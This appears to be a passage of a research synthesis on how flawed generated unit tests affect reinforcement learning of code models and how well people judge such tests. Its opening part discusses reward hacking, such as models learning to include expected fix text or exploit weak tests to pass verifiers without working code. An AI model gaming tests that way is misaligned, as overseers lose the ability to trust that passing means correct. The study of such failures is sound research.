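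Zhang found no sign that the models learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewards going to false accepts did not grow in the main runs or in 800-step runs with two other small models, although only one of those two had enough data to rule out modest growth. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. In one exploratory analysis, the first model improved less on new tasks with weak tests, but a second model showed the opposite.

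This result probably differs from the "python" result because that word earned a reward on every task, whereas a gap in one MBPP test set rewarded particular mistakes on one task. Flaws that recur across many tests are therefore the most urgent for a reviewer. For example, Chen and colleagues had to screen out verifiers that search the source files for the text of a fix. If an agent wrote thousands of verifiers this way, a model could learn to include the expected text without making the program work.

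### Weak test sets and larger ones

Generated tests can also be so weak that almost everything passes. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Themis*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random tasks from KodCode, a synthetic collection with generated tests. Nearly all the answers in each group soon passed, so the reward approached 1 and the advantages fell close to zero. The model's average over three coding benchmarks barely changed, going from 57.2 to 56.7.

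Removing easy tasks and tasks with too few tests raised the result to 57.7, and better tests for the remaining tasks raised it to 58.8. As in HARDTESTS, a model wrote input generators, and running existing solutions produced the outputs. Tests made this way also beat TACO's original tests, by about 1 to 2 points for each of four Qwen2.5 models. Ye and colleagues don't report the variation between repeated runs, so differences this small may be partly due to chance. The stall is clearer, and a reviewer can see it in a reward curve without reading the tests.

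The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the input generators, the full test sets caught 95.6% of a collection of deliberately wrong solutions, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. Ye and colleagues then cut the sets to about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of their original size, keeping tests that exposed errors and those with the longest and shortest inputs. The smaller sets still caught 94.7%.

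More tests can make a reward worse if the expected outputs are unreliable, since one faulty test is enough to fail a correct program. If each of 20 tests had an independent 2% chance of failing a correct program, that program would pass all 20 only 67% of the time.

*Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by voting. One model wrote up to 200 solutions to a problem, another wrote up to 100 tests, and the solution that passed the most tests was selected. With GPT-4o writing the tests, using more of them raised the share of problems solved by 11 points for Llama3-8B and 5 points for Llama3-70B. More tests helped most on the hardest problems.

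Ma and colleagues trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. Combining the votes of 100 of its tests, instead of using one test, cut false rejects from 38.6% to 22.7% but raised false accepts from 11.2% to 16.5%. The difference *a* − *b* grew from 0.50 to 0.61, so the combined verdict was more informative overall. But Ma and colleagues used the votes only to choose among finished answers. In training, a model could learn to produce the wrong answers that most of the tests accept, and adding more tests would not remove a mistake that the tests share.

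### Where the studies disagree

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the apparent contradictions to the kind of error in each experiment. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped the results of unit tests at random. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the results for every answer in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping them for 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7. Zhu and Kang, who called noisy data destructive, used wrong reference answers that came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 when all were. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* acknowledges that its random flips "do not model persistent verifier blind spots", which are mostly what a reviewer of tests looks for.

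Even random errors can cause large losses. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models with a fixed budget and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Under such a penalty, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts a compromise that depends on *a* − *b*, so longer training might not recover the loss. The theory doesn't explain a result by Lv and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were wrong, though Qwen2.5-7B coped with 40%.

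Completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for Llama models. Because 44 of the 46 training studies in the synthesis used a Qwen model, some of the apparent tolerance of bad rewards may be specific to Qwen.

The studies also disagree about what to fix first. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* recommends prioritising precision, the share of passing answers that are correct, which means removing false accepts. Rad and colleagues recommend increasing *a* − *b*, which depends on both false accepts and false rejects. The two goals conflict when a stricter test also rejects good code. A test that fails every program, for example, has no false accepts but gives a model nothing to learn from. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to repair weak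 test sets were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how flawed verifiers affect the training of agents on long tasks, such as fixing a bug in a repository. Zhang measured the near-zero gap in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. Longer tasks leave more room for shortcuts, and a more capable model is more likely to find them.

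## How well people judge a generated test by reading it

Reading each test alongside its task is the obvious way to catch flaws before the test is used, which can prevent these losses. Researchers have measured several times how often this works. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, which supplied the faulty assertion for `has_close_elements`, comes closest to AI training because language models wrote its assertions. Most of the other evidence involves tests or assertions that older tools derived from a program's behaviour.

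### An experiment with 52 assertions

Kaufman and colleagues took their functions from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from OpenAI, and used assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in an earlier study. They chose 26 functions that had both a correct and an incorrect assertion, and left out assertions that were trivial or very long. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would fail at least one correct output, so all the incorrect assertions cause false rejects. A correct assertion can still be too weak to catch many wrong outputs.

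The 86 participants were Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each worked through ten questions online. Each question showed a function's description and code, one of its two assertions and, in most cases, a comment explaining the assertion. Participants had to assume the code was right and decide whether the assertion described it accurately. About half the assertions they saw were incorrect.

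They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, so they wrongly rejected about 26% of the correct assertions. Random guessing would have caught about as many incorrect assertions but rejected half of the correct ones. The comments made no overall difference to accuracy.

If a lab has 1,000 assertions and 100 are incorrect, a single reader would, at these rates, catch 49 of the incorrect ones and reject 235 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 716 assertions left, 7.1% would be incorrect, down from 10%, which is a small improvement given that the reader would also have rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions. The rates might also be different when flaws are rarer than in the experiment, because people who seldom see a flaw may stop expecting one.

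Participants rated their confidence at about 4 on a 0-to-5 scale, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. A lab therefore couldn't identify unreliable verdicts by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Response times were a little more informative. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who missed it took 97. On correct assertions, the times were nearly the same, at 103 seconds for right answers and 108 for wrong ones. A quick approval is therefore somewhat more suspect than a slow one. But some participants may have spent the extra time confirming an error they had already noticed, so taking longer may not have helped them find it.

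Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice at writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Most participants had between one and ten years of experience, so the study provides little evidence about more experienced programmers. The researchers designed the experiment to study comments and analysed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions only after noticing it in the data. But with about 720 answers, a gap of 25 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

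Participants also rated how fully each assertion covered the function's behaviour. For the correct assertions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with a mutant-based score for how many bugs each assertion could detect, and found a rank correlation of 0.18. They conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but this correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings. A reviewer with such a weak sense of completeness would often falsely accept an assertion that detects few bugs.

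### The `common` function

The gap was widest for a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the values that occur in both, sorted and without repeats. Of the participants who saw its correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct. Of those who saw the incorrect one, 10% recognised it as incorrect. The incorrect assertion was:

```
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
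```

This test goes through the first list, `l1`, and keeps each value that also occurs in the second list, `l2`, and occurs exactly once in the result, `ret`. It then sorts the kept values and compares them with `ret`. The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` counts values in `ret`, where a correct program has already removed repeats, so any repeats from `l1` stay among the kept values. The condition still looks like the check for repeats, and every requirement in the description seems to have a counterpart in the test.

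The lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]` expose the error. A correct program returns `[1]`, but the assertion keeps both copies of 1 from the first list, so it compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]` and fails the correct program.

The function's description includes two examples, and the assertion passes on both. One example contains a repeated value, but the repeat is in the second list, where it doesn't make the assertion fail. A careful reader who tried both examples would have had more reason to trust the assertion.

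The correct assertion has a different weakness:

```
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret)
    and ret == sorted(set(ret))
```

The correct assertion checks that every returned value occurs in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. It never fails a correct program, so participants were right to call it correct. However, it doesn't check that the result contains all the shared values, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass both this assertion and the incorrect one. Someone reviewing tests for use as rewards would have to reject both and ask for something like `ret == sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))`, which compares the result with all the shared values.

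The figures for single functions are rough. Each assertion got about 14 answers on average, so 10% is probably one or two people, and `common` was the most extreme of 26 functions. Results for the others varied widely. For `has_close_elements`, 77% recognised the correct assertion and 18% caught the incorrect one. For `match_parens`, which decides whether two strings of brackets can be joined into a balanced one, 82% caught the incorrect assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one.

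### How ten programmers reasoned

To find out how people reach these verdicts, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers, seven of them professionals, to think aloud. Each judged three incorrect assertions and two correct ones, for five functions that included `common`, `has_close_elements` and `match_parens`. The researchers identified five strategies, which people often combined:

- **Clause comparison:** matching each part of the assertion with a part of the function, to see whether anything is missing or different.
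- **Logic walk-through:** following the data through the assertion step by step.
- **Positive examples:** trying an input and output that the assertion passes.
- **Negative examples:** trying an input and a correct output that the assertion fails.
- **Intuition:** deciding that the assertion looks right or wrong without a systematic check.

Comparing an assertion with the description clause by clause worked well when the assertion had left something out. One participant saw at once that an assertion for `any_int` didn't require its inputs to be whole numbers. A reader using the same strategy is likely to approve the incorrect assertion for `common`, because each clause plausibly matches part of the description. Only a negative example, such as `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, proves that assertion wrong.

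People used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and wanted to confirm it. Only a few people tried to break an assertion that seemed right. Reviewers may therefore never try a negative example on a wrong assertion that looks right, even though it could expose the error.

People relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements and got 7 of those 12 wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. This doesn't prove that relying on intuition causes mistakes, since people may use it when an assertion is too hard to work through.

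The ten programmers did much better than the survey participants. They called 29 of the 50 assertions incorrect, and 30 actually were. They made 11 mistakes, so if every session ended in a verdict, they caught 24 of the 30 incorrect assertions (80%) and rejected 5 of the 20 correct ones. The average detection rate in the survey for the same five functions was 49%. Explaining each step to a researcher may make people check more thoroughly. But this was a small group with more experience than most, and every assertion came with an accurate comment, so other explanations are possible.

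### Tests that record a fault

In these experiments the code was correct, but the assertion could be wrong. A test can also record the output of faulty code, as `assert ratio(7, 2) == 3` does for the version of `ratio` that drops the fraction. To recognise that such a test is wrong, the reader has to know what the code should have done. Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, studied this problem with 54 master's students on a software-testing course. The tests came from IntelliTest, a Microsoft tool that chooses inputs by analysing a program's code and writes the resulting outputs into assertions.

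Each student worked on one of two open-source libraries, NBitcoin or Math.NET, in which the researchers had planted three faults. The students had up to about an hour to judge 15 tests against the comments documenting the code. They had the whole project open in a development environment and could run and debug the tests. But a test that records a fault passes on the faulty code, so a pass didn't show that the test was correct.

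The median error rate was 33% on tests that recorded a fault and 25% on sound ones. Only two of the 54 students made no mistakes, and every test misled at least one student. On average, students caught 77% of the fault-recording tests in the NBitcoin library and 60% in Math.NET. There were so few planted faults that missing one could change a student's rate considerably.

Some of the false alarms probably arose from gaps in the documentation. One sound test in Math.NET used the number 171. The library's documentation stated that factorials of numbers above 170 overflow, but not what the code returns when they do. The code correctly returned infinity, but many students apparently expected an error. On a sound NBitcoin test that required an error, wrong answers outnumbered right ones. Assertions that the code must raise an error may therefore be unusually hard to judge, and they were common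 among the bug-recording tests of Charoosaei and colleagues.

Students took about two minutes per test on average. Years of programming made no significant difference to their accuracy. Those with one to two years of industry work raised more false alarms than those with less than six months (27% versus 16%), but this was one of several comparisons and may be a coincidence. In an exit survey, the students were divided on whether they felt confident in their answers. By contrast, confidence was uniformly high in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, where participants rated each answer separately.

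Honfi and Micskei (2019), in *Classifying generated white-box tests*, repeated the study with two more libraries, bringing the total to 106 students. The median error rate over both kinds of test was 20%. The first result was therefore not limited to the original two libraries, although it may have been somewhat high.

### The same difficulty with older tools

Even before language models wrote assertions, readers were better at recognising correct ones than incorrect ones. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 students in South Korea invariants, which are statements that should hold whenever a program runs. A tool called Daikon had inferred them from 1,000 random tests of each program. Like the participants in the newer experiment, the students had to assume that the program was right. On average, they misjudged 9% to 32% of the correct invariants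 and 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the program and the university.

The students worked on paper and had only 24 to 42 seconds per invariant, so haste may explain some of the errors. Avoiding others required thinking of an unusual case. One incorrect invariant stated that reading the top of a stack returns `null`, Java's value for "nothing", exactly when the stack is empty. To see the mistake, a student had to think of putting `null` itself on the stack. Staats and colleagues found no strong link between accuracy and grades, experience or the length of the invariant.

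All of these experiments asked people to find assertions that would fail a correct result. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019) also asked about assertions that would pass a wrong one, in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*. They reused the Java programs from the South Korean study and gave six assertions to each of 33 students and 6 professional developers. Daikon inferred some of the assertions and people wrote others. Participants had to say whether each assertion could cause false rejects, could cause false accepts, or had neither flaw.

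Participants were right 29% of the time and answered "I don't know" in another 22% of cases. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right a third of the time. Participants identified false rejects in 21% of cases and false accepts in 27%. These figures understate how often they noticed that something was wrong, because naming the wrong flaw counted as a mistake. Professionals were right 48% of the time and students 25%. This is the clearest advantage for experience in any of these studies, but it is based on six people.

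### Crowd workers and testers at work

The best results come from an experiment with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *CrowdOracles* (Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, 2013) used EvoSuite, which writes tests for Java programs and, like IntelliTest, records what the code does. Workers saw a test and the documentation and marked each assertion as right, wrong or impossible to judge.

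When anyone could take part, workers identified only 20% of the wrong assertions. The researchers then admitted only people who had passed a short test with three similar questions. These workers caught 86% of the wrong assertions about a stack, a standard Java class with clear documentation and planted bugs, with a false alarm rate of about 8%. On four harder cases with real bugs and poorer documentation, they caught 78%, but the false alarm rate rose to about 38%. The last two figures are imprecise because the harder cases contained only seven assertions.

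In one example, the documentation seemed to mean that a table created with a size of 174 would have a capacity of 174. The assertion gave the capacity as 3, which was the library's real behaviour. Only 35% of the answers correctly said that the documentation was insufficient to judge. Even good reviewers can't make up for a missing specification, and they often have nothing else to judge by when models write tests for new tasks.

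| Study | Material | Flawed items caught | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 49% | 26% |
| Honfi and Micskei (2017) | IntelliTest tests | 67% (median) | 25% (median) |
| Staats and colleagues | Daikon invariants | 41–74% | 9–32% |
| Pastore and colleagues, selected workers | EvoSuite tests of a stack | 86% | 8% |
| Pastore and colleagues, selected workers | EvoSuite tests, harder cases | 78% | 38% |

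Developers seldom label tests as right or wrong in their ordinary work. They edit them, delete them or leave them alone. In *Does Automated White-Box Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?*, Fraser, Staats and colleagues (2013) studied a task closer to this. They gave 49 people, mostly computer science students, an hour to test a Java class containing five planted faults. Some wrote the tests themselves, while others started from EvoSuite's tests and had to correct any assertion that had faulty behaviour as its expected result.

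The testers who used EvoSuite found no more faults than those without it, although their tests sometimes covered far more of the code. They also finished with more tests that failed on the correct version of the class, a statistically significant difference for two of the three classes. In a training pipeline, such tests would reject correct solutions. The testers may have overlooked some of these errors and run out of time before reaching others, since they spent most of the hour analysing EvoSuite's output.

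### From these experiments to tests used as rewards

Nobody in these studies reviewed tests that were in use as rewards, and the differences from that setting don't all affect the detection rate in the same direction. Reviewers at a lab can run a test on inputs they choose, while the South Korean students had only paper and the online questionnaire didn't require participants to run code. A lab can also select its reviewers and give them more than two minutes. These advantages should raise the detection rate.

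However, the experiments used short functions or small classes, while a verifier for a repository task may depend on code in many files. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex code to make the problem worse. They also argue that their results should hold for newer models, because they measured people's understanding rather than models' abilities. That is reasonable for any given assertion, but newer models probably make fewer obvious mistakes, and automatic filters remove some of those. Reviewers at a lab may therefore see fewer flaws than the participants did, but those flaws may be harder to spot.

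### Trust in AI or the effort of finding a counterexample

Kaufman and colleagues offer two possible reasons people miss incorrect assertions more often than they reject correct ones. People may tend to accept whatever an AI produces, or establishing that an assertion is wrong may take more effort than confirming that it is right.

A tendency to accept can explain only part of the errors. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, separates people's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from their readiness to say yes. It measures that ability as

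*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For this experiment, *d′* is *z*(0.490) − *z*(0.261), or about 0.6. According to the model, a reader with the same ability and no tendency to accept would judge about 62% of each kind correctly. The detection rate would rise from 49% to 62%, but the false alarm rate would also rise, from 26% to 38%. Making reviewers more suspicious would therefore exchange some missed flaws for false alarms, and they would still miss more than a third of the flaws.

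The tendency to accept may also have little to do with AI. Staats and colleagues predicted and then observed the same pattern with Daikon, which is not a language model. They reasoned that a reader accepts an invariant unless they think of a counterexample, so someone who stops searching too soon will accept it, however little they trust the tool. Uniform trust in the tool also wouldn't explain the result for `match_parens`, where most people rejected the correct assertion.

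The crowd workers' results also fit the second explanation. A test of a stack gives readers a specific input, so they only have to work out the right answer, whereas a general assertion like the one for `common` requires them to find an input on which it fails. But the workers had also passed a selection test and were judging a familiar class, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having a specific input.

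Two experiments could separate the explanations. The first would show all participants the same assertions, but tell half that an AI wrote them and half that an experienced colleague did. If trust in AI is the cause, those told that an AI wrote them should miss more errors. The second would give some participants several inputs, including one that exposes the error, such as `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, and ask them to work out what the assertion does with each. If the main obstacle is finding a counterexample, these participants should catch far more errors, even when they know that an AI wrote the assertion. In that case, a lab would gain more by giving reviewers good inputs than by warning them not to trust the model.

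## What the reviewer is shown: explanations, form of the test and order of reading

A plain-English explanation is easier to produce than a set of well-chosen inputs, because the model that writes a test can explain it at the same time. A lab can also change how the test is written and what the reviewer reads first. Researchers have run experiments on all three, but not with tests that were being used as rewards.

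### Explanations

Kaufman and colleagues predicted that comments would help people judge an assertion, depending on their quality. Each assertion came in five versions, four with a comment and one without. The researchers classified each comment by imagining it as an assertion and asking whether that assertion would pass and fail the same results as the real one. The table shows the versions for the correct assertion about `common`.

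| Version | Compared with the assertion | What the comment claimed about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Equivalent | Every value is in both lists, and the result is sorted without repeats |
| Over-specified | Stricter | The same, and each value occurs exactly once in each list |
| Under-specified | Looser | Every value is in both lists, and the result is sorted |
| Incorrect | Stricter in one way, looser in another | It contains all the values that the lists share |
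| No comment | – | – |

Contrary to the prediction, even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy over no comment, whether the assertion was correct or not. Participants also took longer when they had a comment to read, spending about 115 seconds on a question with an exact comment and 94 on one without.

Under-specified comments seem to have made participants less accurate. The odds of a correct verdict were 0.58 times the odds with an exact comment, roughly a drop from 67% to 54% correct. Participants were also more confident with these comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The accuracy result is the weaker of the two, with a p-value of 0.037 and no correction for comparing several kinds of comment. The researchers report no similar drop for over-specified or incorrect comments.

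Even a good comment might not help, because an exact comment on a wrong assertion accurately describes the wrong condition, and the reader still has to compare that condition with the task. A vague comment can hide the detail on which the assertion and the task differ. For the incorrect assertion about `common`, a comment that left out how the assertion counts repeats would read much like the task.

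The notation doesn't seem to be the main difficulty either. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, most of them unfamiliar with formal logic, to check rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. A set of rules was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win. Participants saw the rules as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. They averaged 45% with three possible answers. When the rules allowed a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants found one winning plan and stopped looking. Rules that allow a losing plan resemble a low-coverage test, so translating such a test into English may not make the gap easier to see.

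A comment might be more useful if it gave evidence for an assertion instead of restating it, for example by quoting the sentence in the task that requires the assertion. A reviewer could then look for that sentence in the task and would notice if it wasn't there. Neither experiment tested this.

### The form of the assertion

Kaufman and colleagues also looked at whether people judged some kinds of assertion more accurately than others. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that people were more often right about assertions of that form than about the rest. The examples are illustrations.

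| Form | Example | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | `isinstance(ret, int)` | 2.10 | 0.005 |
| Arithmetic equality | `ret == a + b` | 2.07 | 0.002 |
| Implication ("if A, then B") | `not ret or a > 0` | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Property of the elements | `all(v > 0 for v in ret)` | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The researchers ran these exploratory analyses after seeing the main result, again without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the last two differences are borderline. With only 52 assertions, a form could also look easy because it happened to occur with easy functions. The incorrect assertions had slightly more branching logic than the correct ones, but this did not explain why people judged them less accurately.

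The think-aloud sessions suggest why form might matter. In 31 of the 50 judgements, participants read the English description or comment first and then checked their understanding against the code. Assertions that had been easy in the survey tended to allow comparison clause by clause. Survey participants had judged five of the ten assertions with at least 75% accuracy, and everyone in the think-aloud study used clause comparison for four of those five. With such an assertion, a reader can spot a missing requirement because a phrase in the task has no matching clause, and an invented requirement because a clause has no matching phrase in the task.

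The faulty assertion for `has_close_elements` is hard to check this way, because its opening, `not ret or`, makes it an implication and the task contains no such condition. This version follows the task:

```
assert ret == any(abs(x - y) < threshold
    for x, y in combinations(numbers, 2))
```

Python's `combinations(numbers, 2)` produces every pair of entries at different positions in the list. Each part of the assertion now has a counterpart in the function's description:

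| Description | Assertion |
|---|---|
| "Check if" | `ret ==` |
| "any two numbers" | `any(… for x, y in combinations(numbers, 2))` |
| "closer to each other than given threshold" | `abs(x - y) < threshold` |

The new version also removes both of the original's errors.

Matching clauses can still mislead a reader, as in the incorrect assertion for `common`. One remedy is to give each requirement its own line:

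```
assert all(v in l1 and v in l2 for v in ret), "value not in both lists"
assert all(v in ret for v in l1 if v in l2), "shared value missing"
assert len(ret) == len(set(ret)), "value repeated"
assert ret == sorted(ret), "values out of order"
```

A reviewer can check each line without thinking about the others, but the first two lines state properties of every element, which people tended to judge less well. The single line `ret == sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))` is equivalent and shorter. An experiment could easily show which version reviewers judge more accurately, but for now the choice is a matter of taste.

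The text at the end of each line is a failure message, which appears if the assertion fails. Developers rarely write these messages. Aljohani, Mollah and Do (2025), in *Assertion Messages with Large Language Models (LLMs) for Code*, had four code models write messages for 216 Java tests and used another model to rate them. The best model scored 2.76 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for the developers' own messages. Adding a comment that described the test raised its score to 2.97. The ratings don't show whether a message helps anyone notice a wrong assertion.

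Evidence on readable names has the same limitation. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhancing the Understandability of Generated Unit Tests* (Deljouyi, Koohestani and colleagues, 2024) presents UTGen, a tool that uses a language model to improve the names, data and comments in EvoSuite's tests. A survey of the field, *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), reports that in an experiment with 32 participants, developers fixed more bugs with UTGen's tests but found some of the comments too general. However, fixing a program with the help of a test is a different task from judging the test. UTGen instructs its model to leave the data and logic alone when adding names and comments, so a wrong expected result could remain in a test with a better name. For example, the mistake in `assert ratio(7, 2) == 3` would look deliberate in a test called `test_ratio_rounds_down`.

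### Concrete examples and general rules

An example such as `ratio(7, 2) == 3.5` asks less of a reader than a rule about every input. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built a tool around such examples, called TiCoder, and described it in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. When a programmer asks for a function, a model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, and asks the programmer about the test that divides the programs most evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

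min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*)

A test scores 0 if every program passes it and 1 if exactly half do. When a test scores near 1, TiCoder can discard about half of the programs whether the programmer says the test is right or wrong.

In a user study, 15 programmers each completed three short Python tasks. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. One version of the tool showed only the five programs. Another first asked the programmer to judge two tests written by GPT-3.5. A third hid the tests' expected outputs and asked the programmer to supply them. The last two versions then removed any program that conflicted with the programmer's answers. Programmers completed 40% of the tasks correctly with the plain version, 84% when they judged tests and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant.

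These results can't be credited to the examples alone, because right answers about the tests removed one or two wrong programs and left the programmers fewer to choose from.

Their answers to individual tests are more relevant to reviewers. One function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list `[1, 2, 4, 6]` the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the expected output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output answered 3. Some of the people who accepted 0 may therefore not have worked it out, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have missed the error if the model had proposed 3. On another task, the model wrongly expected a function that requires lowercase letters to accept `"Hello_world"`, and everyone who judged that test rejected it. With only about five people per combination of task and tool, these results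 are illustrations, not detection rates. They do suggest that reviewers who supply the output themselves will make more mistakes of their own, although the model's answer can't sway them.

None of these studies gave people the same requirement as both an example and a general rule. The closest comparison is Siu and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which people decided whether one particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. They were right more often than people who had to consider every possible plan in the capture-the-flag game, but they also had training in formal logic and only two possible answers. They still found mismatches harder to recognise than matches, so a concrete case doesn't remove the tendency to accept.

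An example such as `ratio(8, 2) == 4` checks only one input. General assertions cover more but are harder to judge, so it makes sense to show a reviewer both. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested how well models turn descriptions into general conditions, and found that adding automatically generated tests to a hand-made set exposed wrong conditions that would otherwise have counted as correct. A computer did the checking, so this is evidence that extra examples can reveal a wrong condition, but not that people would notice it. TiCoder's scoring rule could help choose the examples by favouring inputs on which several candidate programs disagree.

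### Reading the test first

In ordinary code review, the reviewer sees changes to both the program and its tests. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, examined whether it matters which the reviewer reads first. They had 92 developers, most with several years of professional experience, review changes to an open-source Java project that contained bugs and maintainability problems, such as misleading names. A browser tool showed either the tests or the program first, and reviewers could switch between them freely. The table shows the average share of problems they found.

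| Problems | Tests first | Program first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintainability problems in the tests | 18% | 13% |
| Bugs in the program | 28% | 33% |
| Maintainability problems in the program | 8% | 21% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. After adjusting for review time, experience and the code under review, starting with the tests more than tripled the odds of finding a bug in them. Reviews took about seven minutes in either order. The two code changes contained only nine bugs in total across the tests and the program, so the exact percentages could easily differ with other bugs.

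*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) summarises this experiment as finding no significant effect on the overall quality and quantity of review comments. This is consistent with the table, because reviewers mostly shifted their attention from one file to another. That shift is worthwhile for someone whose job is to review a test. Reading the tests first is the best-supported advice on presentation, although reviewers who did so still missed 60% of the bugs in them.

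The benefit may come from being read first and have little to do with tests. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted two bugs in a five-file Java change and gave it to 106 participants, swapping the first and last files for about half of them. One bug was an unhandled boundary case. Of the participants who had its file first, 61% found it, compared with 36% of those who had it last. For the other bug, a missing `break` statement, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet for each bug, about three quarters or more thought its position had not affected whether they found it. A verifier with many tests would presumably have the same problem, so a lab could put the riskiest tests first or vary the order between reviewers.

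Of 103 developers whom Spadini and colleagues surveyed, 18% always or almost always started a review with the tests, and 40% never or almost never did. Some argued that they could not tell whether a test checked the right things until they understood the program. That is reasonable when the program is the best guide to what it should do, but a training task comes with a description, which should give the reviewer another way to learn the intended behavior.

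### The task, the reference solution and sample attempts

None of these experiments varied the other material that a reviewer can see, so advice about it rests on reasoning. Reviewers most clearly need the task description, because without it they can't tell that `assert ratio(5, 0) is None` adds a requirement the description doesn't contain. They also need to move easily between the description and the test. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (2018), a study of how developers review test files, found that navigating within a review was one of their main problems. Showing the description and the test side by side would take little work.

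When to show the reference solution is less clear. It can settle what the output should be for a difficult input, but it can also make accidental behavior look like a requirement. If the reference version of `ratio` happens to return `None` when the second number is 0, the invented assertion will seem justified. A sensible order would be the task, then the test, then the reference solution, so that the reviewer compares the test with the task before seeing how one program behaves. The experiment by Kaufman and colleagues can't test this order, because every participant saw the function's code and had to assume that it was right.

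Showing reviewers sample attempts could supply the counterexamples that people rarely look for. If a program that always returns an empty list passes the assertion for `common`, showing the two together makes the missing requirement hard to overlook. But attempts by one model may share the same mistakes, and a reviewer who sees only those could miss a gap that the next model's attempts would reveal.

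Siu and colleagues also propose showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, instead of asking them to approve or reject one. They expect this to reduce the tendency to accept. For `common`, a reviewer would see two different assertions and have a reason to look for a list on which the two disagree. The method would need a third option, "neither", because both assertions may be flawed, as they were for `common`.

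## How many reviewers, with what training and what rule for rejecting a test

Readers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues missed about half of the incorrect assertions. To catch more, a lab could add readers, choose and train them more carefully, or reject a test as soon as anyone objects to it. The best-documented attempts are reviews of SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks for coding agents. People wrote the tests in both, for pull requests in ordinary software projects, so these reviews show what groups of reviewers catch but not how often models write bad tests. Model-written tests probably have the same kinds of flaws, because a model that writes tests from a reference solution is checking one existing fix, much as the developers were.

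### Three reviewers, each with a veto

In SWE-bench, a model must fix reported bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. Its change counts as correct if it passes the tests that the project's developers added with their own fix and doesn't break tests that passed before. Some of these tests rejected correct changes, and some bug reports were too vague to act on, so OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

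OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks with particular care and used them as an entry test for the developers who would review tasks. Every developer had to pass it and got detailed feedback along the way. The developers didn't need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to read the code. Three of them then reviewed each task separately, each scoring the report and the tests from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant the task was unsuitable. OpenAI used the most severe of the three scores, so a single reviewer could remove a task.

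This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. At least one reviewer thought the tests were unfair to correct solutions in 61.1% of tasks, and at least one thought the report was too vague in 38.3%. OpenAI expected the rule to remove some good tasks, but accepted this to be more confident in the rest. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the remaining tasks.

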